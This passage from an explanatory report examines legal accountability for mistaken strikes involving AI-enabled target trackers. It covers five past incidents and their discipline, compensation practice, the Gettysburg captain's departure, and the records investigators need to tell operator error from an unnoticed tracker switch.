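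Bo agrees that a gap already exists but does not think it is inevitable. Bo also does not think human and machine errors can be neatly compared, because few statistics exist on human targeting errors and people increasingly choose targets with the help of software. Bo also warns against blaming the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, pilots were still held responsible even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. An operator who approved the right truck could similarly be blamed for being the last person to touch the controls. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

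Existing law can deal with a person who knew the risk and a state that skipped a feasible check, but it largely leaves out the official who bought an untested tracker in good faith. Heller is right that ordinary weapons have this problem too, but nobody has the error rates needed to show whether the gap is larger for them or for autonomous weapons. When a tracker switches from one truck to another unnoticed, investigators also lose some of the usual evidence, because they can't ask anyone why the second truck looked like a target.

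### What happened after five mistaken attacks

Only some of these attacks led to public discipline, and none is known to have led to a criminal trial.

| Incident | Official finding | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Human error and equipment failure, but no war crime | 16 people, through administrative measures |
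| Kabul, 2021 | An honest mistake, partly due to confirmation bias | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Misidentification and breaches of the military's own rules | Two officers dismissed and three commanders reprimanded |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" | Unspecified measures |

Discipline did not depend on the number of deaths. The Vincennes killed 290 people, more than the other four incidents combined, and nobody was punished. At Kunduz and in Gaza, investigators identified people who had broken specific rules. An unnoticed identity switch may therefore go unpunished unless the crew had an explicit order to recheck the target.

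The Kunduz investigation reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* criticizes the investigation for citing no authority that distinguishes "human errors" from violations of the law of war. Alex Whiting, a former war-crimes prosecutor, argued that the strike might be a war crime if recklessness is enough. Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and know of no US service member held criminally responsible for such mistakes.

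States have often paid without admitting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655. After Kunduz, it paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. It also offered condolence payments to the family in Kabul. Pacholska warns that the form of payment doesn't show whether an attack was lawful, because states sometimes pay this way even after clear violations.

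#### Why the Gettysburg's captain left

Accounts differ on whether Captain Justin Hodges's departure from command of the Gettysburg was a punishment. He left on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that he "was relieved from his post" and that the Navy would not specify what "other accountability actions" it had taken, which suggests that he was punished. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Navy officials said at the time that he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. The Washington Times describes the departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether he was fired for cause.

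The confusion probably comes from the word "relieved". In the Navy, a new captain relieves the old one at any change of command. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word this way, gives no cause and notes that Hodges had taken command in February 2023. Three weeks later, the Navy removed the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman after a collision, and its *Commanding Officer of USS Harry S. Truman Relieved* (2025) gave the reason as "a loss of confidence in his ability to command".

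The evidence therefore favours a routine departure, though Hodges may still have been disciplined in some other way. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* said that measures across the incidents ranged from removing watch qualifications to procedures under military law, but saw no obligation to publish the results.

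### The records an investigator needs

After a strike on the wrong truck, an investigator has to establish whether the operator selected that truck or the tracker switched to it later. A few records would usually show which happened.

| Record | If the operator selected the wrong truck | If the tracker switched |
|---|---|---|
| Image from the moment of selection | Shows the wrong truck | Shows the right truck |
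| Raw video up to impact | The marker stays on one truck | The marker moves to another truck |
| Association scores and rejected pairings | Need not show any doubt | May show a close rival at the bridge |
| Times of human confirmations | Show when someone could have noticed the wrong selection | Show whether anyone checked after the bridge |

The investigator also needs a record of every change to the track's number and labels, with its time and source. This would show whether a third possibility occurred, that someone attached a report about one truck to the other's track. The video should be the original, at full resolution and without markers drawn over it, because a compressed copy may not show the dent that distinguishes the trucks. Engineers could also rerun the tracker on that video, with the same software version and settings, to see whether it repeats the switch.

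To judge the operator, the investigator has to know what was on the screen, because the operator may not have known about the 29% alternative even if it was logged. All the clocks also have to agree. In the Vincennes investigation, timing uncertainty of less than a minute made it hard to tell what had caused the later false reports. If the switch happens in a missile's own seeker, the evidence is lost unless the missile transmits its data before impact.

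Heller expects digital records to make intentional crimes committed with autonomous weapons easier to trace. The records can help only if the software saves the relevant data, and many trackers immediately discard the pairings they reject. Hathaway and Khan list inadequate video and incomplete or inaccurate strike logs among the problems with American investigations of civilian casualties.

No treaty specifically requires armed forces to keep association scores or rejected pairings. States must investigate suspected war crimes, which gives them a reason to preserve evidence, but that duty doesn't specify what data to record. The Pentagon's AI principles, which its directive applies to weapons, call for auditable methods and data sources but don't list these records. The traceability requirement in the UN draft is not binding. The Senate committee's draft defence bill comes closest because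 it would require weapons to record target selection data. Whether this covers rejected pairings would depend on how the Pentagon interprets "target selection", because a tracker that moves an approved track number to another truck has not formally selected a new target.
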